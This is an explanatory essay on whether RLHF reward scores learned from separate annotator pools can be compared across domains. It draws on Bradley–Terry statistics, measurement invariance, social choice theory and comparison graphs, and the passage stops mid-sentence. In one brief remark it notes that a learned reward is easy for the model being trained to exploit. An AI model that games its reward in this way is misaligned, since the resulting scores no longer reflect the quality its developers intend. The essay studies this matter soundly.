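# Whether reward scores can be compared across domains labelled by separate annotator pools

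## How a reward model gets its scores and who labels the data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible.

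The choices often come from more than one group of people. Programmers may judge the answers about code while another group judges the answers about everyday life, and nobody compares a piece of code with a piece of advice. The reward model still scores both on what looks like a single scale. A score of 2 for code may not mean the same as a score of 2 for advice, but several common ways of using the scores assume that it does.

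### From choices to scores

A user sends a language model a *prompt*, and the model returns a *response*. To make a *preference label*, an annotator reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. On some labelling forms, the annotator also rates how much better it is, for example on a five-point scale. Lambert's open textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most teams record only which response was preferred and discard the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, however, Meta trained the reward model to separate the two responses' scores by a wider margin when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale.

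A *reward model* is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and it gives each pair of prompt and response a single score. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a score. In the standard method, annotators choose between responses instead of scoring them, so training has to infer the scores from those choices, using a rule that relates scores to choices.

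The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A reward model's score is the logarithm of that strength. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

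$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap.

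Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a label with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that means making this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change the model more than labels that agree with them.

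This pull determines the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first. At a gap of 1, each of the 73 pulls the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and each of the other 27 pulls them together with a force of 0.73. The totals cancel, so the gap settles at 1. If 90 people had chosen the first response, the gap would have settled at about 2.2. The gap therefore measures how reliably people chose one response over the other, and does not directly measure how much better they thought it was. Real datasets seldom have 100 labels for one pair. Many pairs have only one label, and the network generalises from similar pairs.

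The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and cautions that the result is "not an absolute measurement device". Each difference is between two responses to the same prompt, even when labellers rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert recounts that labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

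### Who supplies the labels

An *annotator pool* is a group of people whom one organisation recruits, trains and manages together to label preference data, such as one vendor's staff or a panel of specialists. A laboratory that wants hundreds of thousands of labels has practical reasons to use more than one pool. Labelling companies have limited capacity, and a buyer that depends on a single vendor has no alternative if quality drops. Annotators also need to read the language of the responses they judge, and a company with good Korean staff may have none who read Swahili. Subject expertise matters at least as much as language, because someone who cannot follow a program is liable to judge a coding answer by how tidy and confident it looks.

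The same considerations tend to keep each prompt inside one pool. A coding prompt goes to people who can judge code. Sending it to a second pool as well means paying for it twice, and a manager with a fixed budget will usually prefer to label a new prompt instead. Pools may also use different instructions and software, which makes it harder to organise shared prompts.

Laboratories publish little about these arrangements. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, mentions outside annotation vendors, but their role there was to help build sets of mathematics and science questions, not to choose between responses. Reports show more clearly that laboratories combine labels from different sources to train one reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a single reward model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, selected votes from the public chatbot-comparison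 site Arena, and synthetic safety examples.

A *domain* is a set of prompts that share a subject, task or language. In an invented example, a laboratory collects labels in two domains. In the coding domain, a user pastes in a function that crashes on an empty list and asks for a repair, and professional programmers at one vendor label the responses. In the everyday advice domain, a user asks how to tell a flatmate that the rent is late, and general annotators at another vendor label the responses. The laboratory trains one reward model on both sets of labels. The model gives a score of 2 to both a clean repair and a tactful reply, and a score of 1 to both a clumsy repair and a blunt reply.

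Within each domain, these numbers mean that annotators in that pool should choose the better response about 73% of the time. But no annotator chose between the clean repair and the tactful reply, so no label directly supports treating their scores of 2 as equal.

### Ranking within a prompt and comparing across prompts

Whether this matters depends on how the laboratory uses the scores. Some uses only rank responses to one prompt. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes several responses, say sixteen, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. All sixteen responses answer the flatmate question, so it doesn't matter how their scores compare with those of the coding responses.

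Other uses compare scores across prompts. A laboratory may use a single score threshold to decide which responses to show users or which examples to keep in a dataset. Some training algorithms subtract a baseline, a reference level of reward, from each score and reinforce responses that score above it. If all prompts share one baseline, a coding response that scores higher than an advice response is reinforced more strongly.

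Adding 3 points to every advice score raises the tactful reply to 5 and the blunt reply to 4. Their gap is still 1, so the predicted probability is still 73%, the model fits every label in the dataset as well as before, and best-of-n selection still picks the tactful reply. But a threshold of 1.5, which used to admit only the tactful reply, now admits both. The average of the four scores also rises from 1.5 to 3. If training uses that average as the shared baseline, it will encourage the blunt reply and discourage the clean repair.

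Real scores can differ between sets of prompts by much more than 3 points. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, used the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Before training, *Rufus-Air* ran that model over the chosen and rejected responses in three public preference datasets.

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average length of chosen response, in tokens |
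|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

In all three datasets, the average chosen response scores higher than the average rejected one. But the average rejected response in the Arena data scores about 16 points above the average chosen response in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A filter that kept every response scoring above zero would keep the typical rejected Arena response and discard the typical chosen HH-RLHF response. *Rufus-Air* warns against reading the scores this way, noting that they "carry no shared zero across datasets".

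Different people labelled the three datasets, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the annotator pools. One reward model produced all the scores, and the responses differ enormously in length and probably in quality. Some of the 16 points may reflect those differences in quality, but we can't tell how many from the table.

The same recipe's final training stage penalises overlong responses only when their raw score is positive, so zero is the cut-off for every prompt. If a set of prompts had responses that mostly scored below zero, most would avoid the length penalty, whereas in a set scoring around 15, nearly every overlong response would be penalised. The problem is limited because the developers trained this stage on HH-RLHF prompts alone, and their model's own responses do not necessarily score as low as the stored ones. Still, the recipe compares scores across prompts even though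 its developers knew that the scores had no common zero.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, take the strict view that Bradley–Terry scores have meaning only within one prompt. They work for a company that develops a different kind of reward, which outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They consider a reward comparable across prompts when it is *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities it implies match observed frequencies. Their experiments mostly cover mathematics and reasoning, where answers can be checked against an answer key, which is not possible for preferences over advice.

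### Scalar reward models in late 2026

*Scalar* reward models, which output only a number, are no longer the only kind in use. The main alternative is the *generative reward model*, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict, often following a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models entirely with rubrics and a generative judge for tasks that can't be checked mechanically. The judge is the *policy* itself, meaning the language model being trained, and according to the report, this arrangement needs only a small set of human annotations.

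NVIDIA has moved the same way but still buys human labels. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reads two responses together and predicts a score for each, plus a ranking score. When developers supply several principles, it does this for each one and then forms an overall judgement, and only that judgement determines the reward. By October, the judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compared every response with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and the reward was the mean of the scores on the separate rubrics. The training data include newly collected preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a fixed reference, and the reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that a response beats it.

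*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the documentation is often partial.

Scalar reward models are still used. Agnihotri and Kapoor call Bradley–Terry models the default, which seems a fairer description of smaller and open projects than of the largest recent training runs. One reason is that scalar models work well at small sizes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that they did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models improved little when scaled up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *Rufus-Air* used its 8-billion-parameter scalar model only in the last training stage, because a learned reward is easy to exploit and starting late gave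 the model being trained less time to do so. That stage raised the trained model's win rate on a benchmark of creative-writing prompts from 39% to 53%.

*GLM-5* combines fixed rules, generative judges and what it calls outcome reward models. According to the paper, the outcome models provide steady signals and efficient training, while the generative judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. Lambert points out that writers use "outcome reward model" in several senses, so the term alone does not show how these models were trained.

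Replacing the scalar model with a judge does not by itself make scores comparable. A judge that only ranks the responses to one prompt gives no information about how responses to different prompts compare. Kimi K3's judge, as Agnihotri and Kapoor describe it, works this way, running a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A judge that outputs a grade has the same problem as the reward model in the coding and advice example, because it may grade more strictly in one domain than in the other. A fixed reference response gives each prompt a zero point, "as good as the reference". But if the reference model writes weak code and excellent advice, equal scores in the two domains will still stand for unequal quality.

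*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows how a scoring design can make rewards hard to compare across domains. The project trains language models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the developers multiply the mean by 5, so valid scores run from 5 to 25. They wrote a different judging prompt for each domain, much as a laboratory might give each annotator pool its own instructions. Some predictions also go through a program that returns 0 or 1, which the developers rescale to 0 or 25. This gives both methods the same maximum, but a prediction that fails the program's check gets 0, while the judge's lowest valid score is 5. The rescaling also doesn't establish that a 20 under one domain's judging prompt is equivalent to a 20 under another's.

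## What it means for two scores to be comparable

The clean repair and the tactful reply both score 2. Somebody who calls those two numbers comparable could mean any of four things, and each claim in this list includes the ones before it:

1. *Order*: within each prompt, the better response has the higher score.
2. *Differences*: a gap of 1 point stands for the same improvement in both domains.
3. *Levels*: responses with equal scores are equally good, whichever domain they come from.
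4. *Same quality*: the scores in both domains measure one and the same thing.

The last claim is the strongest only because it includes the others. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers both measure temperature, but a reading of 20°C corresponds to 68°F.

### Offset, scale and standard

Suppose every response has a true quality $q$, and the reward model's score in domain $d$ is

$$r = a_d\,q + b_d, \qquad a_d > 0.$$

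The *offset* $b_d$ is a constant added to all scores in the domain, and the *scale* $a_d$ multiplies all score differences. Suppose the clean repair and the tactful reply both have quality 2, and the clumsy repair and the blunt reply both have quality 1. If both domains have a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, each score equals the quality.

Adding 3 points to every advice score, as in the earlier example, is an offset. It preserves the order of the scores and the differences between them, but changes their levels. Multiplying the advice scores by 2 instead moves the tactful reply to 4 and the blunt one to 2. The tactful reply still scores higher, but the same improvement now looks twice as large in advice as in coding, and the blunt reply ties with the clean repair. So when the scales differ, neither differences nor levels can be compared across the two domains.

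Training compares responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own offset, even within one domain. A point also has no natural size. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens (2025)* found that reward models differ strikingly in the scale and range of their scores, though it compared separate models, not annotator pools within one model. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores (2026)*, every reward model and judge tested gave significantly different average scores to different languages.

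Annotator pools can also differ in the standard they apply. If the programmers reward correct code and the advice annotators reward tact, the same-quality claim fails, and multiplying the scores or adding a constant can't convert one quality into the other. Whether differences or levels are equal then depends on a decision about how much tact is worth how much correctness. A bad standard can also put responses within a domain in the wrong order. Annotators who judge code by its tidiness will prefer a tidy repair that crashes to an ugly one that works, and a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will rank the two the same way.

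How much of this matters depends on what a laboratory does with the scores.

| Use of the scores | Claim it needs | Mismatch that upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Order | A bad standard |
| Reinforcing responses that beat the average for their own prompt, by the size of the gap | Differences | Scale |
| Choosing between two versions of a language model by average score on the same prompts | Differences | Scale |
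| One threshold for all prompts | Levels, but only at the threshold | Offset or scale |
| One baseline shared by all prompts | Levels | Offset or scale |
| Finding the domain in which the language model is weakest | Levels | Offset or scale |
| Treating high scores everywhere as evidence of one trait, such as helpfulness | Same quality | Any of the three |

The row on two versions of a language model averages scores from different domains. Adding a constant to every score in one domain doesn't change the gap between the versions, because both answer the same prompts, but rescaling that domain's scores can change which version wins. If version A scores 3 on a coding prompt and 1 on an advice prompt, and version B scores 1 and 2.5, A leads by 4 to 3.5 in total. Adding 3 to both advice scores makes the totals 7 and 6.5, so A still leads by half a point. Doubling the advice scores instead makes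 the totals 5 and 6, so B wins.

### Scales of measurement

In the 1930s, a British committee debated for seven years whether sensations can be measured, and could not agree on what measurement is. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by classifying scales according to which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. An *ordinal* scale, such as mineral hardness, allows any change that preserves order. An *interval* scale allows only changes of the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive constant, because its zero represents none of the quantity.

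Bradley–Terry scores for one prompt fit none of these exactly. Their zero is arbitrary, so a score of 4 is not "twice as good" as a score of 2. Doubling the scores, however, would change a predicted 73% into 88%, so the choices fix the unit. (The strengths behind the scores do form a ratio scale, since adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number.)

Stevens's classes are of limited use here because they describe one scale at a time. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales, but a rise of 10 degrees is a larger change in temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Someone who had seen only one of the two thermometers could not discover this by testing how well it works. Scores are comparable across domains only if the constants $a$ and $b$ are the same in both.

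### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who compare groups of people test for exactly that. They call the property *measurement invariance*, and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined it as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w).$$

Here $w$ is the hidden quality, $x$ the observed score, $v$ the group and $F$ the distribution of scores. Once we know the quality, also knowing the group should not help us predict the score.

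In practice researchers test a simpler model. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, write person $i$'s answer in group $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $f$ is the hidden quality and $\varepsilon$ is error. The intercept $\nu_j$ is an offset and the loading $\lambda_j$ is a scale. *Configural* invariance requires that the same questions measure the quality in every group. *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings, which makes differences comparable. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, and only then may a researcher compare group averages. Steenkamp and Baumgartner (1998), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance in Cross-National Consumer Research*, tied these requirements to what a researcher wants to do with the measurements, much as the table above does for reward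 scores.

Psychologists therefore test the last of the four claims first. If configural invariance fails, the groups' answers may reflect different qualities, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which examines a health questionnaire, rules out any comparison of scores. A laboratory has a little more freedom. Even if it knows that code scores track correctness and advice scores track tact, it can decide to treat a 2 in each as deserving the same reward, though that equality is then a policy rather than a measured result.

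Equal levels are hard to get even under good conditions. Zercher and colleagues examined three survey questions about universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, with 173,071 respondents in 15 European countries over six rounds, which made 90 groups. The exact test supported comparisons of averages among only 37 of the groups. A looser test, which tolerates small differences in offset and scale, supported them among 73. These were national samples, not annotator pools, and everybody answered the same three questions, which is an advantage that separate pools lack.

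Meredith's definition also requires the whole distribution of scores to match, including its spread, which offsets and scales leave out. For example, responses of quality 1 might be scored against a threshold of 1.5. If scores scatter around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.25 in coding and 1 in advice, about 2% of these coding responses and about 31% of the advice responses pass, even though the average score is right in both domains. Meredith had hiring and admissions in mind, where people with the same qualifications would have different chances of selection depending on their group.

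### Comparing gains between persons

Welfare economists face the same problem when comparing people instead of domains. A policy may help one person and hurt another, and their individual choices do not reveal whether the gain is larger than the loss. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He proved that without such comparisons, no rule can turn everybody's rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result.

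Sen (1999), in a Nobel lecture, attributed the problem to the information that Arrow had excluded. Votes rank alternatives for each voter, but they don't directly compare one person's well-being with another's. Knowing the relative sizes of each person's own gains doesn't help either without a common unit. A laboratory has much the same problem if its scores fit well within each domain but nothing connects them across domains.

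Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977) describes conditions of this sort as making particular kinds of information "inadmissible", meaning that the social judgement must stay the same when that information changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the formulas, in which each person's welfare $W_i$ is replaced by $a_iW_i + b_i$. If the judgement must stay the same even when $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ from person to person, gains are not comparable between people. If $a$ is the same for everyone but $b$ can differ, gains are comparable. If both are the same for everyone, levels are comparable too.

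*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) illustrates the first kind of comparison with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. To give the ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, you compare how much each friend would gain, regardless of how happy they were beforehand. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's utility, so it also needs only comparable gains. The average score used to choose between two versions of a language model is a utilitarian sum with prompts in place of people. John Rawls's *maximin* principle judges a society by its worst-off members, so it needs comparable levels, as does a laboratory looking for its model's weakest domain.

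A threshold rule requires less comparability than either of these. The encyclopedia describes a "head-count" rule, which counts how many people fall below zero and requires only that zero mean the same for everyone. The length penalty in *Rufus-Air*, which applies only to responses with positive scores, is a rule of this type. It would be fair across domains if a score of zero marked the same quality in each, even if no other score did.

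Harsanyi also shows why comparing levels is a stronger requirement than comparing differences. If the sizes of each person's own gains are meaningful, matching two of one person's levels with two of another's also matches the gaps between them, which gives a common unit for all other gains. Someone who accepts only rankings can compare levels without comparing gains, but Bradley–Terry scores contain more information than a ranking.

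Scores can be partially comparable. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that earlier writers had considered only full comparability and none. His Nobel lecture gives the example of Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined loss, whatever the exact units. Similarly, suppose a laboratory knows only that a point in coding is worth between half a point and two points in advice. A change that gains 3 points in coding and loses 1 in advice is then an improvement, because the gain is worth at least 1.5 advice points. If the change gained only 1.5 points in coding, the gain would be worth between 0.75 and 3 advice points, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether it outweighed the loss.

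### Hurried annotators and less concerned ones

So far the true quality $q$ has been given. Real annotators supply only choices, and the same choices can come from quite different people. Let $\Delta u$ be how much better an annotator thinks one response is, and let $\tau$ measure how erratically the annotator chooses. A natural extension of the Bradley–Terry rule is

$$P(\text{better response chosen}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta u}{\tau}\right).$$

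Suppose first that the two pools have the same tastes and both value a certain improvement at 2 units. The coding annotators take their time, so $\tau = 1$ and they choose the better response 88% of the time. The advice annotators have to hurry, so $\tau = 2$ and they choose it 73% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 2 in coding and 1 in advice, even though both pools value the improvement equally. The difference claim is false, and doubling the advice scores would correct the mismatch.

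Two pools can also be equally careful, both with $\tau = 1$, but differ in how much better they think the better response is. The programmers think a clean repair is 2 units better than a clumsy one, while the advice annotators think tact is only 1 unit better than bluntness. They choose the better response 88% and 73% of the time, as before, and the reward model learns the same gaps of 2 and 1. This time the difference claim is true, and doubling the advice scores would be a mistake.

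Since the formula contains only the ratio $\Delta u/\tau$, more labels of the same kind won't separate the two cases. Haste could be detectable if it instead made annotators choose at random on some pairs. Annotators who did this for 39% of their labels and judged the rest carefully would also choose the better response 73% of the time here, but they could never exceed about 80%, however obvious the choice. A pool with 95% agreement on easy pairs can't be choosing at random that often, though it could still be more erratic because of a larger $\tau$.

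Harsanyi compared people's utilities by assuming a single function $V(A, R)$ that gives anyone's utility from their situation $A$ and their personal characteristics $R$, so that all differences between people lie in $R$. For annotators, $R$ would include how long they spent on each label and what their instructions told them to value. Harsanyi conceded that our estimates of this function are poor, especially for people from other backgrounds, but insisted that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. That seems right for differences in hurry, because the time spent on each label is evidence separate from the choices themselves. It is harder to say what evidence would show that programmers care twice as much about clean code as other people care about tact.

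### Whether a proof can be as good as a poem

Even perfect knowledge of the annotators might not settle whether a certain proof is as good as a certain poem. Some philosophers doubt that the question has an answer until someone specifies what the two are being compared for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that a comparison needs a covering consideration, some respect in which the two things are better or worse. The number four and the colour blue can't be compared for tastiness. In *Value, Commensurability, and Practical Reason (2004)*, how two goods compare depends on the reasons for choosing between them. On this view, a teacher picking a text for a geometry class can rank the proof above the poem, someone planning a wedding can rank them the other way, and there is no further fact about which is better.

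Joseph Raz's example of two careers lends some support to the doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a person could become a successful lawyer or an equally successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. The same test applies to the proof and the poem. If they were exactly equal, tidying one line of the proof's notation would make it better than the poem, but few people would say it does. Reward scores can't represent this relation because they are ordinary numbers. If the proof and the poem both score 2 and the tidier proof rises to 2.1, the proof ranks higher.

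A defender of comparison can reply that we are only unsure which is better, and that a small improvement rarely removes a large uncertainty. They can also point out that two things may be comparable without a common unit, since we can sometimes know that one is better without knowing by how much. Neither reply gives a way to assign numbers, so anyone who wants a single scale has to propose something that can be measured for both proofs and poems. There are at least three candidates.

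One possible common scale for scores is the chance of beating a reference answer, which recent generative judges already use. Another is the chance of being correct. Lambert explains that outcome reward models estimate this chance from answers individually labelled right or wrong. Training a Bradley–Terry model on pairs of right and wrong answers does not produce the same estimate. A third scale is based on the trades a user would accept. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences (2025)* proposes asking labellers how much they would pay for a better response, so that an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

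With invented figures for one proof and one poem, the three measures give three different verdicts:

| Measure | Proof | Poem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference model's answer | 40% | 70% | The poem is better |
| Chance of being correct (for the poem, of keeping to the sonnet form requested) | 95% | 80% | The proof is better |
| What the user would pay to have it rather than nothing | $5 | $5 | They are equal |

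The arithmetic is correct, but the poem does well against the reference partly because the reference model writes dull poems. If the reference poem were 1.5 points better, the scored poem's chance of beating it would fall from 70% to 34%, below the proof's 40%, even though neither the proof nor the scored poem had changed. Correctness can be checked against an answer key in mathematics, but for a sonnet it covers only the form, and it can't distinguish a beautiful correct proof from a clumsy one.

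Money is a doubtful common scale for labellers from different pools, although it looks the most general and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that it provides a natural calibration across labellers. A programmer who earns $80 an hour and offers $8 for a better answer gives up six minutes' pay, and so does a general annotator who earns $20 an hour and offers $2. The programmer values the improvement four times as much in dollars, but they value it equally in working time. Sen's warning about deprivation also applies, because people who have learned to expect little may adjust their desires to what they can get. Speakers of a language that chatbots serve badly might therefore offer a good price for a mediocre answer.

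Believers in a common measure are right that each of these quantities has a true value, which a laboratory could estimate. But the sceptics have the better case on which quantity to use, because that depends on what the laboratory is trying to decide. A laboratory deciding whether to replace its reference model should care about the chance of beating it. One deciding which answers to release without human checking should care about correctness. One deciding whether to spend its next month on proofs or on poetry should care about how much users would gain from an improvement in each, and it can compare those gains without judging whether today's proof is as good as today's poem.

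## What comparisons can and cannot fix

Suppose a laboratory has decided what its scores should measure. It still has to infer them from choices between answers to the same prompt, and those choices contain no information about levels. Adding 3 points to every advice score left the fit unchanged in the earlier example, and so does a much larger family of changes. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define a new reward $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For a label with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$,

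$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + c(x) - r(x,y_r) - c(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this gap, so the two rewards have the same loss on any set of labels. The function $c$ might add 3 to every advice score, subtract 40 from every score in Korean, or add a different random number for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, treats rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent and calls the ambiguity a "well-known under-specification issue".

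The derivation doesn't depend on who the annotators are. If one pool labelled both domains but only compared answers to the same prompt, the reward levels would be just as uncertain. Separate pools make the problem harder to fix, because someone must be able to judge both a repair and a tactful reply.

Unlike a model trained on comparisons, a model trained to reproduce absolute ratings can't freely shift all of a prompt's scores, because the shift moves them away from the ratings. To test how much this matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained versions of a small model on 5,239 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Every version learned the rating differences within each prompt. One also learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third learned no averages.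 Each version then picked the best 30% of all the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without averages ranked responses within a prompt best, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the version with correct averages. But the responses it picked were 0.12 points less helpful on average. The version with shuffled averages did about as badly as the one without averages. The experiment concerns prompts, not annotator pools, but it shows that a model can get better at the task its labels define while getting worse at comparing across prompts.

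### The comparison graph

A *comparison graph* has a point for every rated item and a line between any two items that somebody compared. Score gaps add up along a path of these lines, so if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 0.5 higher than C, then A scores 1.5 higher than C, even if nobody compared A with C. A *connected component* is a group of items linked by paths to each other but not to any item outside the group. All the scores in a component can shift by the same amount without affecting the fit.

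A graph with $K$ components leaves $K$ free constants in the scores, one for each component. One of them is harmless, because raising every score by the same amount changes no comparison between items. The other $K-1$ are offsets between components. For example, the clean and clumsy repairs form one component, and the tactful and blunt replies form another. If the repairs score 2 and 1, the replies could score 2 and 1, 5 and 4, or −98 and −99.

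If we knew the exact choice probabilities, a connected graph would be enough to determine all the scores up to one constant. Estimating the scores from a finite set of labels requires a stronger condition. Ford proved in 1957 that unique, finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the graph must be *strongly connected*, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. If the clean repair wins all ten of its comparisons with the clumsy one, a larger gap between their scores always fits better, so no finite gap fits best.

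Ford's condition also applies to a *bridge comparison*, which joins two components. If one person compares the clean repair with the tactful reply and prefers the repair, the graph becomes connected. But no advice response has beaten a coding response, so the best fit puts all the advice scores infinitely far below the coding scores. If the repair wins three of four such comparisons, the gap between the two responses' scores is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and the tactful reply gets a score of 0.9.

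Recent work measures how precisely a connected graph determines a gap. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each comparison as a wire with a resistance of 1. Ten direct comparisons between two items are ten wires in parallel, with a total resistance of 0.1, while a chain of ten single comparisons has a resistance of 10. For $n$ items whose true scores $u$ stay within a fixed range, and a graph that is sufficiently well connected overall, they prove that the estimates $\hat u$ very probably satisfy

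$$\big|(\hat u_i - \hat u_j) - (u_i - u_j)\big| \lesssim \sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

$R_{ij}$ is the resistance between items $i$ and $j$, $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. If $m$ bridge comparisons join two domains, the resistance between an item in one and an item in the other is at least $1/m$, no matter how many labels there are within each domain. With no bridges, the resistance is infinite and $\lambda_2$ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee about gaps between the domains.

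Reward model data are about as disconnected as possible, because every prompt starts as its own component. Fang and colleagues list about 136,000 comparisons among 53 language models in the Arena data, which rank the models themselves, whereas HH-RLHF has about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that $N$ responses usually come with only $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$.

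If every response in HH-RLHF had its own free score, there would be about 160,000 free constants, one for each pair. Ford's condition would also fail within every pair, because one response won the only comparison, so the fit would make every gap infinite. Reward models learn useful, finite gaps from such data, so they must get information from outside the graph.

### Sharing across prompts

A reward model shares parameters across responses, using one network to compute all the scores instead of storing a separate number for each. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe each prompt as having its own Bradley–Terry model, which the network unifies with all the others. Fang and colleagues conclude that a disconnected comparison graph is "not problematic" when a shared function produces the scores. If this also held for the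 overall level of scores in each domain, what the network learned about clear explanations in coding would help to place the advice scores, and nobody would need to compare a code repair with an advice reply.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove exactly when this works for a simple kind of sharing. They study questionnaires in which people choose between alternatives with known features, and the score is a weighted sum of the features. In one of their examples, four items have two features each and form two components:

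- The first component contains items with features (0,0) and (1,1).
- The second contains items with features (0,1) and (1,0).

To connect this with the running example, let the first feature mean that an answer solves the user's problem and the second that it is easy to follow. The first component is coding and the second is advice. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the coding gap is $w_1 + w_2$ and the advice gap, in favour of the reply that solves the problem, is $w_1 - w_2$. Suppose annotators prefer the (1,1) repair 95% of the time and the (1,0) reply 73% of the time. Then

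$$w_1 + w_2 = 3, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 1,$$

so $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The repairs score 0 and 3, and the replies score 1 and 2. The better repair is 1 point above the better reply, although nobody compared them and the graph is disconnected.

Li and Xu's general condition concerns the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. Let $A$ contain the features, with one row per item, and let $C$ have one column per component, with a 1 for each item in that component and a 0 for every other item. With $p$ unrestricted weights and $K$ components, the choice probabilities determine the weights exactly when

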